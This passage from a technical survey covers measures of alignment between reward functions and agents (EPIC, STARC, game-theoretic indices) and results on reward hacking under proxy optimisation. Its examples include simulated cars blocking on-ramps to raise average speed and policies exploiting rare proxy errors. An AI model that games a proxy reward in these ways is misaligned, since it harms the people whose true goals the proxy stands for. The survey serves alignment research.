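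EPIC has neither guarantee. Its bound on the loss scales with the overall size of the rewards, which can be enormous even when policies differ little in the reward they earn. For example, two reward functions could agree on huge rewards for impossible steps but disagree about everything the agent can do, and their EPIC distance would be close to 0 even though their preferences were opposed in practice. Skalse and colleagues also prove that EPIC can assign a positive distance to reward functions that rank all policies alike. DARD can too, because impossible steps still influence it. It also came with no regret bound.

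Any two metrics that are both sound and complete are within constant factors of each other. Skalse and colleagues call this "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between reward functions. The choice of metric still matters somewhat, because two such metrics can disagree about which of two reward functions is closer to a third.

"STARC: A General Framework For Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" tested 223 candidate measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions, in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. It calculated how well each measure's distance between two reward functions correlated with the regret from optimising the wrong one. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC metric most like them. Measuring size and distance by adding up absolute values instead of squares raised the STARC metric's correlation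 to 0.873. Keeping EPIC's first step but choosing the other steps poorly lowered the correlation to 0.052.

Estimating the distance in a large environment is harder. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with four others on a scale where 2 means opposite. The estimated distances were 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. They expected this order, but the true distance to the shaped copy is 0. They attribute the error to noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute values.

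### Distances in later work

Missing data is a problem for all these measures. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 possible steps if an agent can jump between any two squares, but fewer than 400 if it moves only to neighbouring ones. They generated 1,000 reward functions that differed only by shaping, so EPIC's first stage should have given the same result for each. It did when the data included every step. The results had a standard deviation of 2.84 when about a third of the steps were missing, and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

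The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance averages over the steps that tend to appear in the data and provides an upper bound on regret. It does not build on STARC because STARC's conversion requires the value of a policy in every state, which can take nearly as much computation as training a policy. Skalse and colleagues consider this acceptable because the policy stays fixed and standard methods can estimate its value. STARC offers a stronger guarantee but requires more computation.

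The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distance metrics particularly when data with the true rewards is available. For instance, *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC to check reward models that process images and text. Fine-tuning brought these models closer to the true reward in every environment tested, which suggests that the policies trained on them did not improve merely through a chance side effect of shaping.

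A smaller distance does not always mean a better-trained agent. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function for a robot and revises it after seeing how the trained robot performs. For four such systems, it measures the EPIC distance between the generated rewards and each benchmark's own reward, over ten runs of five rounds each. On ten robot-arm tasks, the average distance was about 0.2 or 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Over the rounds of revision, the distance fell significantly in 1 of the 40 combinations of system and task and rose significantly in 10. The distance had almost no rank correlation with the robot's score (−0.08 on these tasks and +0.08 on four others).

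This doesn't contradict the maze experiment, where the learned rewards had distances from 0.04 to 0.78. The language models' rewards were mostly much closer to the benchmark's than random ones were, so there was less variation in distance to base predictions on. EPIC's guarantee also concerns optimal policies, and an agent with limited training may do better with a reward that is easy to learn from than with one closer to the benchmark's.

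### One-sided concern

All the scores in this section except regret are symmetric, meaning they stay the same if the two agents are swapped. Gleave and colleagues consider symmetry an advantage in a distance measure, and they reject an alternative partly because it lacks this property. But one agent can care about another that doesn't care about it in return.

Suppose H wants only a warm room, while A wants light for itself and warmth for H, and weights the two equally. If heat and light can each be on or off, the correlation between H's and A's utilities over the four combinations is 0.71. It would be the same if H wanted heat, A wanted light, and each gave the other's wish about 41% as much weight as its own. We therefore can't tell from the correlation alone whether concern is one-sided or mutual, or whether there is any concern at all, since A might simply like warm rooms.

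The difference matters when one agent decides for both. In the one-sided case, if A decides, it turns on the heat and the light, and H loses nothing. If H decides, it turns on the heat but has no reason to turn on the light, so A may get only half of what it could have had. Regret, calculated separately for each agent, is 0 for H and up to half the range of utilities for A.

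## Measuring overlap from games and from play

In 2021 Alex Turner asked how to turn a two-player payoff table into a number for how aligned the players are. He treated constant-sum games as the least aligned and common-payoff games as the most aligned, and asked how to score the games in between. He thought that rescaling either player's payoffs shouldn't change the number. It would probably depend on the players' strategies as well as on the table, and one player's alignment with the other might differ from the reverse. If A always cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma and B always defects, A seems to be aligned with B, but not the other way around. Correlation can't show this difference, because it gives the pair a single score however they play.

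### What a payoff table leaves out

Some people who answered Turner thought the question was confused because the payoff table already fully determines alignment. They defined alignment as a common-payoff game and its absence as a constant-sum game. Turner replied that he wasn't assuming players choose their best responses. His example was the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

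| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Suppose Row and Column are both hunting the stag. If Column switched to the hare, Column would lose 1 and Row would lose 4. A partner who would switch seems less aligned with Row than one who would stay, although the payoff table is the same in both cases.

The objection is right if the numbers are utilities, which already include any concern for the other player. In that case, a partner who would deliberately make that switch doesn't have the utilities in the table. Turner's question makes sense if the numbers are material payoffs, such as money or years in prison, or if we want to measure what players do instead of what they prefer.

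The psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut separated material payoffs from motives in 1978. Their "given" table records what each person would get from each outcome, considering only their own interests. Their "effective" table records what they act on once they have taken the other person into account. Suppose two prisoners each add half of the other's payoff to their own. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes:

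| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

The correlation between their payoffs rises from −0.69 to 0.24. Row still does better by defecting if Column cooperates, but now does better by cooperating if Column defects.

A player's choices can also show how much weight it gives to the other's payoff. In the original dilemma, a player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 and saves the other 3, so it must value the other's payoff at least two-thirds as much as its own. A player who defects against a defector keeps 1 and denies the other 4, so it must value the other's payoff at most a quarter as much as its own. These inferences assume that the player cares only about the two payoffs and that both are measured in the same unit, such as money.

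### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, answered Turner with a measure of how well B's play serves A. Hold A's strategy fixed and consider everything B could do. B's alignment with A is

(E[u_A] − min E[u_A]) / (max E[u_A] − min E[u_A]).

E[u_A] is A's expected utility from what B actually does, and the minimum and maximum are the worst and best that B could have done for A. The result runs from 0 to 1, and rescaling A's utilities doesn't change it. The formula doesn't include B's utilities.

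In the prisoner's dilemma, Row always does better when Column cooperates. So whatever Row does, Column's alignment with Row equals the probability that Column cooperates. If Row always cooperates and Column always defects, Row's alignment with Column is 1 and Column's alignment with Row is 0, as Turner wanted.

When A has no move, the measure is 1 minus the ratio of A's regret to A's range of utilities. With all four outcomes available, H's assistants Copy and Top-only score 1, Near and Unrelated score 0.67, and Opposite scores 0. But Opposite would score 1 if it chose w by mistake. Turner accepts that, on this measure, a selfless player can be perfectly aligned with its opponent in a zero-sum game.

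If we assume that B chooses a best response to A, the score depends on B's own preferences. B then scores 0 in a constant-sum game, because whatever is best for B is worst for A, and 1 in a common-payoff game, because it is best for both. These scores match Turner's two endpoints.

The measure is undefined when the denominator is 0, which happens whenever B can't affect A's expected utility. When Holmes and Moriarty each flip a coin, as they do in equilibrium, neither can affect the other's chance of winning, so neither player's alignment with the other is defined, even though their interests are completely opposed. To avoid this, Kosoy lets B move second, after seeing A's choice. Moriarty would then get off at Holmes's station every time, and his alignment with Holmes would be 0. When the payoffs in a table never vary, she prefers to leave the measure undefined.

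The stag hunt has a similar gap. A hunter who goes after the hare gets 3 whatever the other does, so when both hunt hares, neither has an alignment score. If Row hunts the stag with some probability p above 0, Column's alignment with Row is the probability that Column does too. A Column that maximises its own payoff hunts the stag if p is more than 3/4 and the hare if p is less. Its score therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as p passes 3/4, although only its expectations about Row have changed, not its preferences.

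Agents with identical preferences can score well below 1 because they lack information. In the office-supplies example, a robot that had seen the human make two staples made 90 more when θ was 0.49. These were worth 45.9 to the human, while the robot's best option was worth 50 and its worst 44.1. The robot therefore scores 0.31, even though it has the same payoff as the human. The score can also be too high. In the coordination game with equilibria worth 10 and 5, both players score 1 at the equilibrium worth 5, because neither could do more for the other by acting alone.

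Turner calls what Kosoy has formalised "impact alignment", and these cases fit that description. Turner considers his problem solved. One objection to Kosoy's proposal was that it rates a single act, while "aligned" usually describes an agent and how it would behave in many situations. Top-only, for example, scores 1 when w is available and 0 when it isn't. One could answer this objection by treating everything an AI system will ever do as a single move in one enormous game, but then a high score means only that the system's behaviour has high expected utility for us, which we could have asked for without the formula.

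### Stavrianos's measure

Jacob Stavrianos, whose research Turner was supervising, looked for a number that depends on the game alone. He started from two inequalities:

actual total ≤ best attainable total ≤ sum of the players' individual best payoffs.

The "total" is the sum of the players' utilities in one outcome. The last quantity is the sum they would have if every player got their preferred outcome at once, which may be impossible. The three figures are 2, 6 and 10 when both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and 10, 20 and 20 when both are at the worse equilibrium of the coordination game.

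Stavrianos attributes the first gap to poor coordination and the second to misalignment. The coordination game has only the first kind of loss, and the prisoner's dilemma has both. In a constant-sum game every outcome has the same total, so the first gap is always 0 and the whole loss comes from misalignment. His measure is the second gap with a minus sign:

α = max(u₁ + u₂) − (max u₁ + max u₂).

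The maximum value of α is 0, and the prisoner's dilemma scores 6 − 10 = −4.

A game scores 0 whenever some outcome is the best one for both players. All common-payoff games meet this condition, but so do many others, as Stavrianos notes. H and Top-only score 0 because both like w best, although they disagree about every pair of outcomes that excludes it. The flatmates who care about heat and light score 0 if each can have up to 10 units, but 10 − 20 = −10 if they share a 10-unit battery. The score therefore changes when their interests go from compatible to conflicting, a change that their utility functions alone could not show.

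The measure adds the players' utilities, which requires a common unit, and it fails Turner's condition about rescaling. If we multiply Column's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by ten, the best attainable total is 50, reached when Column alone defects. The individual best payoffs add up to 55, so α moves from −4 to −5. Multiplying both players' payoffs by ten would instead move α from −4 to −40, although the players' preferences are the same in all three versions.

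We could first convert each player's payoffs to a scale from 0 to 1. The dilemma would then score −0.8 whatever scale we started with. But suppose each player also had a third move that left both with −95. Each player's scale would have to include that payoff, and the score would become −0.04, close to perfect alignment. The players do share a strong interest in avoiding that outcome, but they still have the same reasons to defect.

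A very good outcome has a similar effect on the original measure. If some combination of moves gave both players 100, α would be 0 even if they had almost no chance of finding it. Stavrianos regards this as a weakness of any measure that ignores the players' strategies, since such a measure can't discount implausible outcomes. He doesn't claim that α is the one correct measure.

### The shared part and the rival part

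Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai (2013) divided two-player games in a different way. If A and B are the two players' payoffs in some outcome, the shared part is (A + B)/2 and the rival part is (A − B)/2. The first player's payoff is the shared part plus the rival part, and the second player's is the shared part minus the rival part. The split turns any table into the sum of a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game. For the prisoner's dilemma, it gives:

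| | Shared part | Rival part |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Only Row defects** | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **Only Column defects** | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| **Both defect** | 1 | 0 |

Row always gains 2.5 in the rival part by defecting. It loses 0.5 in the shared part if Column cooperates and 1.5 if Column defects. The rival gain is larger in both cases, so Row defects.

Kalai and Kalai used the split to work out what two players would get if they could make binding agreements and pay each other. The players would choose the outcome with the largest shared part, then adjust the division by what each could secure by playing the rival part as a zero-sum game. The result is called the "coco value", and for the prisoner's dilemma it is 3 each.

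Demuynck, Seel and Tran (2022), in *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games*, use the same kind of split to measure how competitive a game is when side payments aren't possible. They first subtract each player's average payoff, π̄, so that a constant advantage for one side doesn't count as rivalry. For two players, the index is

‖(π₁ − π̄₁) − (π₂ − π̄₂)‖² / 2(‖π₁ − π̄₁‖² + ‖π₂ − π̄₂‖²),

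where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares over all outcomes. This is the share of the variation in payoffs that belongs to the rival part. It is 0 if the players' interests coincide and 1 if they are opposed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the differences between the two players' payoffs are 0, 5, −5 and 0, with squares that add up to 50. The denominator is 59, so the index is 0.85.

Demuynck and colleagues show the contrast with three games that have the same coco value. One is Kalai and Kalai's example of two hot dog vendors.

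| | Payoffs in the best joint outcome | Payment needed | Payoffs after payment | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hot dog vendors** | 40, 200 | 55 | 95, 145 | 0.51 |
| **Second game** | 95, 145 | 0 | 95, 145 | 0 |
| **Third game** | −180, 420 | 275 | 95, 145 | 0.997 |

Players who can sign contracts reach the same result in all three games. Without contracts, the players in the second game still have every reason to choose the best joint outcome, but the first player in the third game would have to accept a loss of 180 and hope that the other paid compensation. How much two parties lose through rivalry therefore depends heavily on whether they can make enforceable payments, which the payoff table doesn't show.

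The index gives sensible values in familiar games. Suppose two people each have one unit of money, keep as much as they like and contribute the rest to a fund. The fund pays each person α for every unit contributed by either of them. Demuynck and colleagues derive a formula for any number of contributors, which for two reduces to 1/((2α − 1)² + 1). When α is 1/2, a contribution only moves money from one person to the other, and the index is 1. The index falls to 0.8 when α is 3/4, and to 0.5 when α is 1 and contributing costs the giver nothing.

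They also calculate the index for an experiment in which two people divided their resources between joint production and fighting over the product. The index is higher in the version where an advantage in fighting wins a larger share, and participants in that version fought more and earned less. The published values are 0.43 for that version and 0.24 for the other, but the appendix uses an average payoff of 2.5, while its own payoff formula gives 50. With 50, the values are about 0.62 and 0.40, so the index is still higher in the same version.

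### Correspondence and dependence

Kelley and Thibaut had used a similar idea in social psychology decades earlier. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, applied it to departments of a firm. Each party has two actions, and three numbers describe what affects its payoff:

- Reflexive control (RC) is how much its payoff changes, on average, when it changes its own action.
- Fate control (FC) is how much its payoff changes, on average, when the other party changes its action.
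- Behaviour control (BC) is how much its payoff depends on whether the two actions match.

The index of correspondence between parties a and b is

2(RC_a FC_b + RC_b FC_a + BC_a BC_b) / (RC_a² + RC_b² + FC_a² + FC_b² + BC_a² + BC_b²).

The measure runs from −1 to 1. It rises when a party wants to take the action that the other wants it to take, and when both want their actions to match or both want them to differ.

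In Victor and Blackburn's example, a sales manager and a credit manager each approve or reject an order. Each manager values their own decision at 6 and the other's at 3. If the customer is reliable, both managers want two approvals, and the index is 2(18 + 18)/90 = 0.8. If the customer might not pay, the sales manager still wants two approvals but the credit manager wants two rejections. Both products of 18 then become negative, and the index is −0.8.

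The managers affect each other to the same degree in both cases. Victor and Blackburn measure this separately with an index of dependence, which divides FC² + BC² by RC² + FC² + BC². It is 0.2 for each manager with either customer. They use the two cases to argue against earlier theorists, who had assumed that departments are more likely to come into conflict the more they depend on each other. Dependence is necessary both for conflict and for one department to help another.

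The second index also helps to interpret a correspondence of 0. Two flatmates who each control only their own comfort have a correspondence of 0 and a dependence of 0, because neither affects the other. The hunters also have a correspondence of 0, but their dependence is 0.89. For a change from hare to stag, each hunter's RC is −1, and its FC and BC are both 2. On average, each hunter does better by hunting the hare but prefers its partner to hunt the stag, which lowers the correspondence. Both want to hunt the same animal, which raises it. The first effect gives a product of −2 for each hunter and the second gives a product of 4, so the sum is 0.

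For games with two players and two actions each, the competitiveness index is (1 − C)/2, where C is the index of correspondence. When the two players' payoffs vary by the same amount, C equals the correlation ρ between them, and the competitiveness index is the square of the distance √((1 − ρ)/2) that EPIC uses. The three measures come from different fields and differ mainly in that correlation rescales the payoffs, while the other two don't. If we multiply Column's payoffs in the dilemma by ten, the index of correspondence moves from −0.69 to −0.14 and the competitiveness index from 0.85 to 0.57. Both move towards the middle of their range because Column's payoffs then account for nearly all the variation.

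### Axelrod's conflict of interest

In 1967, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a measure of conflict of interest based on bargaining. *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria* (Hausken, 2007) explains it from Axelrod's 1970 book. Each party makes a demand between what it would get if they failed to agree and the most it could get. Conflict of interest is the proportion of pairs of demands that can't both be met.

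Suppose two firms each want the industry to adopt their own technical standard. They get 4 and 3 if it adopts the first firm's standard, 3 and 4 if it adopts the second's, and 1 and 2 if both firms insist. Plot one firm's demand on each axis. The possible pairs fill a rectangle from (1, 2) to (4, 4), with an area of 6. No agreement can satisfy the pairs in the square between (3, 3) and (4, 4), which has an area of 1, so conflict is 1/6. For games like this one, the formula is

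c = (a₁ − b₁)(b₂ − a₂) / ((a₁ − t₁)(b₂ − t₂)),

where a and b are the payoffs under the first and second firm's standards and t is the payoff when both insist. Since c is a ratio of areas, changing either firm's scale doesn't affect it.

Hausken objects that measured conflict falls when disagreement becomes worse for both firms. If both got 0 when they both insisted, the rectangle would have an area of 16 and conflict would fall from 1/6 to 1/16. He thinks it should rise, because each firm now has more to lose by fighting for its own standard, and the other can exploit this by insisting more fiercely. If the second firm lost nothing by insisting, the first would expect it to insist and would give way, so they would never fight.

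His argument works when only one firm can insist without losing anything by it. If both could, each would do at least as well by insisting as by giving way, whatever the other did, so both would insist and they would never agree. Hausken measures how often parties carry out their threats, and Axelrod measures how far their goals are incompatible. Axelrod linked the two by claiming that more conflict of interest makes "conflictful behavior" more likely, other things being equal. Hausken replies that Axelrod never defined such behaviour for games in general.

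### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt compared

The measures agree fairly well about the prisoner's dilemma but not about the stag hunt. The calculation of Axelrod's measure assumes that players do not randomise and that each player's payoff from disagreement is the most it can guarantee itself, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and 3 in the stag hunt. The calculation of Kosoy's measure assumes that Column plays a best response.

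| | Complete conflict | Complete agreement | Prisoner's dilemma | Dilemma, Column × 10 | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation** | −1 | 1 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| **Index of correspondence** | −1 | 1 | −0.69 | −0.14 | 0 |
| **Competitiveness index** | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| **Stavrianos's α** | no fixed value | 0 | −4 | −5 | 0 |
| **Axelrod's conflict** | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
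| **Kosoy's, Column with Row** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 or undefined |

The two hunters are no more aligned than agents with unrelated preferences when measured by correlation, but they are perfectly aligned by Stavrianos's and Axelrod's measures. Correlation and similar measures compare the players' payoffs across all outcomes, including those in which one hunter goes after the stag alone. Stavrianos's and Axelrod's measures depend on whether both players can get what they most want, which the hunters do when they catch a stag together.

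A perfect score on either of those measures doesn't mean that the hunters will catch the stag. Hunting it is the better choice only if the partner is more than 75% likely to join in, so a hunter who doubts this will settle for a hare. If a hare were worth 1 instead of 3, that threshold would fall to 25%. Correlation would rise from 0 to 0.89, while Stavrianos's and Axelrod's measures would stay at 0. In this case, correlation reflects how much the hunters need to trust each other, which depends on the outcomes they are trying to avoid.

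But correlation can also give too much weight to outcomes that no one would choose. Suppose two neighbours get 2 each if they leave each other alone. A neighbour who starts a feud gets −10 whatever the other does, and one who is attacked but didn't start a feud gets 1. Both do best by leaving each other alone, and neither has any reason to start a feud. The correlation between their payoffs is only 0.09, because three of the four outcomes involve a feud. Stavrianos's measure is 0, its maximum, and Kosoy's is 1 for both neighbours if each plays a best response.

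## What optimisation does to partly shared preferences

Correlation gave too much weight to the neighbours' feuds. It is more dangerous to give too little weight to outcomes that an agent would seek out, as happened with the Mirage reward function. Near's correlation with H fell from 0.8 to −1 when only w and x remained possible, and an agent that optimises hard can narrow the range of outcomes similarly.

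### Two goods and one budget

Suppose H's utility is ln(x₁) + ln(x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of two goods and their total can't exceed 10. Agent A controls both amounts and cares only about x₁. Their preferences overlap because H also wants more of the first good when the amount of the second stays the same.

| x₁, x₂ | A's utility | H's utility |
|---|---|---|
| **1, 5** | 1 | 1.61 |
| **5, 5** | 5 | 3.22 |
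| **9, 1** | 9 | 2.20 |
| **9.9, 0.1** | 9.9 | −0.01 |
| **9.999, 0.001** | 9.999 | −4.61 |

At (1, 5), four units of the budget are unused. If A spends them on the first good, H's utility doubles. After that, A can increase x₁ only by reducing x₂, which lowers H's utility, slowly at first. H remains better off than at (1, 5) until x₁ reaches about 9.47. From there A can gain only another 0.53, but H's utility falls without limit as x₂ approaches 0.

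Over the five allocations from (1, 5) to (5, 5), adding one unit of x₁ at a time, the correlation between the two utilities is 0.97 and Kendall's τ is 1. Over the five from (5, 5) to (9, 1), the correlation is −0.92 and τ is −1. Someone who had seen only the first five would conclude that A was almost perfectly aligned with H. A's preferences are the same throughout, and the conflict appears only when A can go past (5, 5). A then reduces the second good only because both goods draw on one budget, not because it wants to harm H.

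### Attributes the objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result. In their model, a state of the world s is a list of attributes, and the human's utility U(s) rises with each of them. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up resources. Each attribute has a minimum level. The human gives a robot a proxy for U that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

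If the robot settles in some state, every omitted attribute must be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could lower one slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

This isn't always bad for the human. If x₂ couldn't fall below 1, A would stop at (9, 1), where H's utility is 2.20, still above the 1.61 at the start. The main theorem identifies when the damage has no limit. For any utility level u, take all the states that are both possible and worth at least u to the human:

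{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}.

Suppose that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states worth at least u to the human is compact, which here means that no attribute can rise or fall indefinitely within the set. Then, whatever incomplete proxy the human chooses, optimising it eventually pushes the human's utility down to any given level or below, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set isn't compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that the robot can optimise fully while the human's utility keeps returning to u or higher.

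Diminishing returns typically produce the harmful case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility added by a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. In the two-good example, the sensitivities are 1/x₁ and 1/x₂. At (1, 5) they are 1 and 0.2, so H benefits when resources move from the second good to the first. At (9, 1) they are 0.11 and 1, so H would benefit from moving resources back to the second. If H's utility were x₁ + x₂, both sensitivities would always be 1, and A could move from (5, 5) to (9.9, 0.1) without reducing H's utility.

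One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Optimising this proxy raises total utility at first, then lowers it below its starting level. The same happens with any other pair of attributes. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, it is highest when each is about 7.1 and the other two are 0. Total utility is then about 14.1, compared with 20 if all four were at 5.

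A proxy can also fail by rewarding something that the true objective does not. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a task in which an agent passes through an intermediate state to reach a goal worth a large reward M, then must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The paper shows that if the proxy gives just M/20 for being in the intermediate state, the agent maximises its average proxy reward by staying there and never reaching the goal.

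Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse one remedy, which is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute that its objective omits. Any increase in the proxy then also benefits the human. Starting from (1, 5), A would leave x₂ at 5 and stop at (5, 5), the best possible outcome for H. Starting from (1, 8), it would stop at (2, 8), where H gets 2.77 instead of the possible 3.22. The remedy assumes that a robot can avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed for it, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to be hard.

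### Unhackable reward functions

The theorem about omitted attributes depends on limited resources. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for proxies that would be safe to optimise in any environment. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total rewards of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

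J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and a change of policy that increases one total can never reduce the other.

For example, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The proxy sometimes gives two outcomes the same score when the owner prefers one of them, but it never ranks the worse outcome higher. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

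Randomised policies make even the better of these proxies hackable. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and nothing otherwise, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy gives the first policy 0.5 and the second 0, but the owner gets 0.5 from the first and 1 from the second.

Skalse and colleagues consider environments with finitely many states and actions, and allow all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may randomise. They prove that in every such environment, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies alike or one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same total reward. We can describe a policy by how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its total reward is a weighted sum of these visit counts. Randomised policies allow small changes in the counts, and if two reward functions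 weight the possible changes differently, some small change will raise one total and lower the other.

A randomised policy is a gamble over courses of action, so the result resembles Schelling's point that agents can rank outcomes the same way and still disagree about gambles. Trivial reward functions are an exception for the same reason that an indifferent assistant satisfies Worley's Statement 1.

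It doesn't help to consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because each set still contains every small variation of some policy.

Finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies in these environments, are different. For any reward function, Skalse and colleagues find another that is unhackable with respect to it, isn't trivial, and ranks the policies differently. They gradually change the original rewards until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. The tie changes the ranking but doesn't count as a reversal.

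*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Suppose the cleaning robot's only possible task is to clean the attic, which it can do never, half the time or always. Any reward function must rank these three policies in that order, in the reverse order or as equal, so two reward functions cannot partly disagree.

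The same paper extends the analysis to agents that share a reward function but have different models of how the environment works. Such agents can also rank policies in opposite ways, and on large sets of policies this is essentially unavoidable. For finite sets, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward function don't guarantee a safe inaccurate model. The paper's weaker guarantee is that reversals stay below a chosen size if the agent doesn't plan too far ahead.

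Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward function for a narrow task can't safely stand in for a person's broader values. They recommend training a policy on learned rewards in a controlled setting and checking it before deployment. They acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. Under it, a pair of reward functions is hackable if the true reward is higher for some behaviour the agent would never discover, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. The definition also leaves out the size of the loss. A tiny error in a reward function usually makes it hackable, but the regret bounds for STARC metrics show that the resulting loss may be tiny too.

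### Staying near known behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it matches what they want in familiar situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this match to define a reasonable proxy. Given a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, a proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

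One of their examples is a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and uses average speed as the proxy, since faster traffic normally means shorter commutes. The optimised cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves fast while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how bad the result can be. Let G be a policy's gain in true reward over the base policy and G̃ its gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

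G ≥ (1/r) × (G̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. It is 1 if the policy does only half of what the base policy does, twice as often, and 4 if it does only a fifth, five times as often. If r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation, the true gain is at least 0.5 when χ² is 1. When χ² is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so it no longer rules out a loss.

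The bound doesn't apply to a policy that does things the base policy never does. If the base policy produced only the five allocations from (1, 5) to (5, 5), x₁ would be a proxy for H's utility with r = 0.97, but this correlation would give no information about H's utility at (9.9, 0.1).

The bound is a reason to maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Language model developers already penalise departures from a starting model, but usually apply Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much probability distributions differ, to the choice of actions. Small changes in actions can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time led to very different blood glucose levels. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five tasks. The figures are median true rewards over five runs, using the best penalty strength they found.

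| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato watering | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base policy** | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| **Proxy, no penalty** | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| **KL penalty on actions** | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| **χ² penalty on states and actions** | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |
| **Trained on true reward** | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not tested |

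Optimising the proxy without a penalty gave much worse results than the base policy in all five tasks, while optimising it with the χ² penalty gave better results in all five. The penalised policy closed 84% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in the traffic task, but only 11% in the pandemic task, where the proxy left out the political damage restrictions cause. The language-model task used a larger reward model in place of the true reward, so its result doesn't measure what people wanted.

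Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that nobody could choose the penalty strength by looking at the true reward in practice, since the true reward is unknown. They also found that the penalised policies sometimes still visited states the base policy never did. Their own method trains a policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward function with the given correlation. In the notation above, that worst case is

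G = rG̃ − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G̃²).

With r = 0.8 and both G̃ and χ² equal to 1, this guarantees a gain of 0.8, compared with 0.5 from the earlier bound. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the method achieved better worst-case returns than the earlier one and competitive true rewards. But it still requires a value for r, and they say there is no principled way to choose one. They tried several and used values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

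The KL penalty can also fail when the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true utility. For instance, it could behave normally except for one answer in 100,000, to which the proxy mistakenly gives a reward of a million, adding 10 to the average. A χ² penalty prevents this if the proxy's variance is finite, because G̃ can't exceed √χ².

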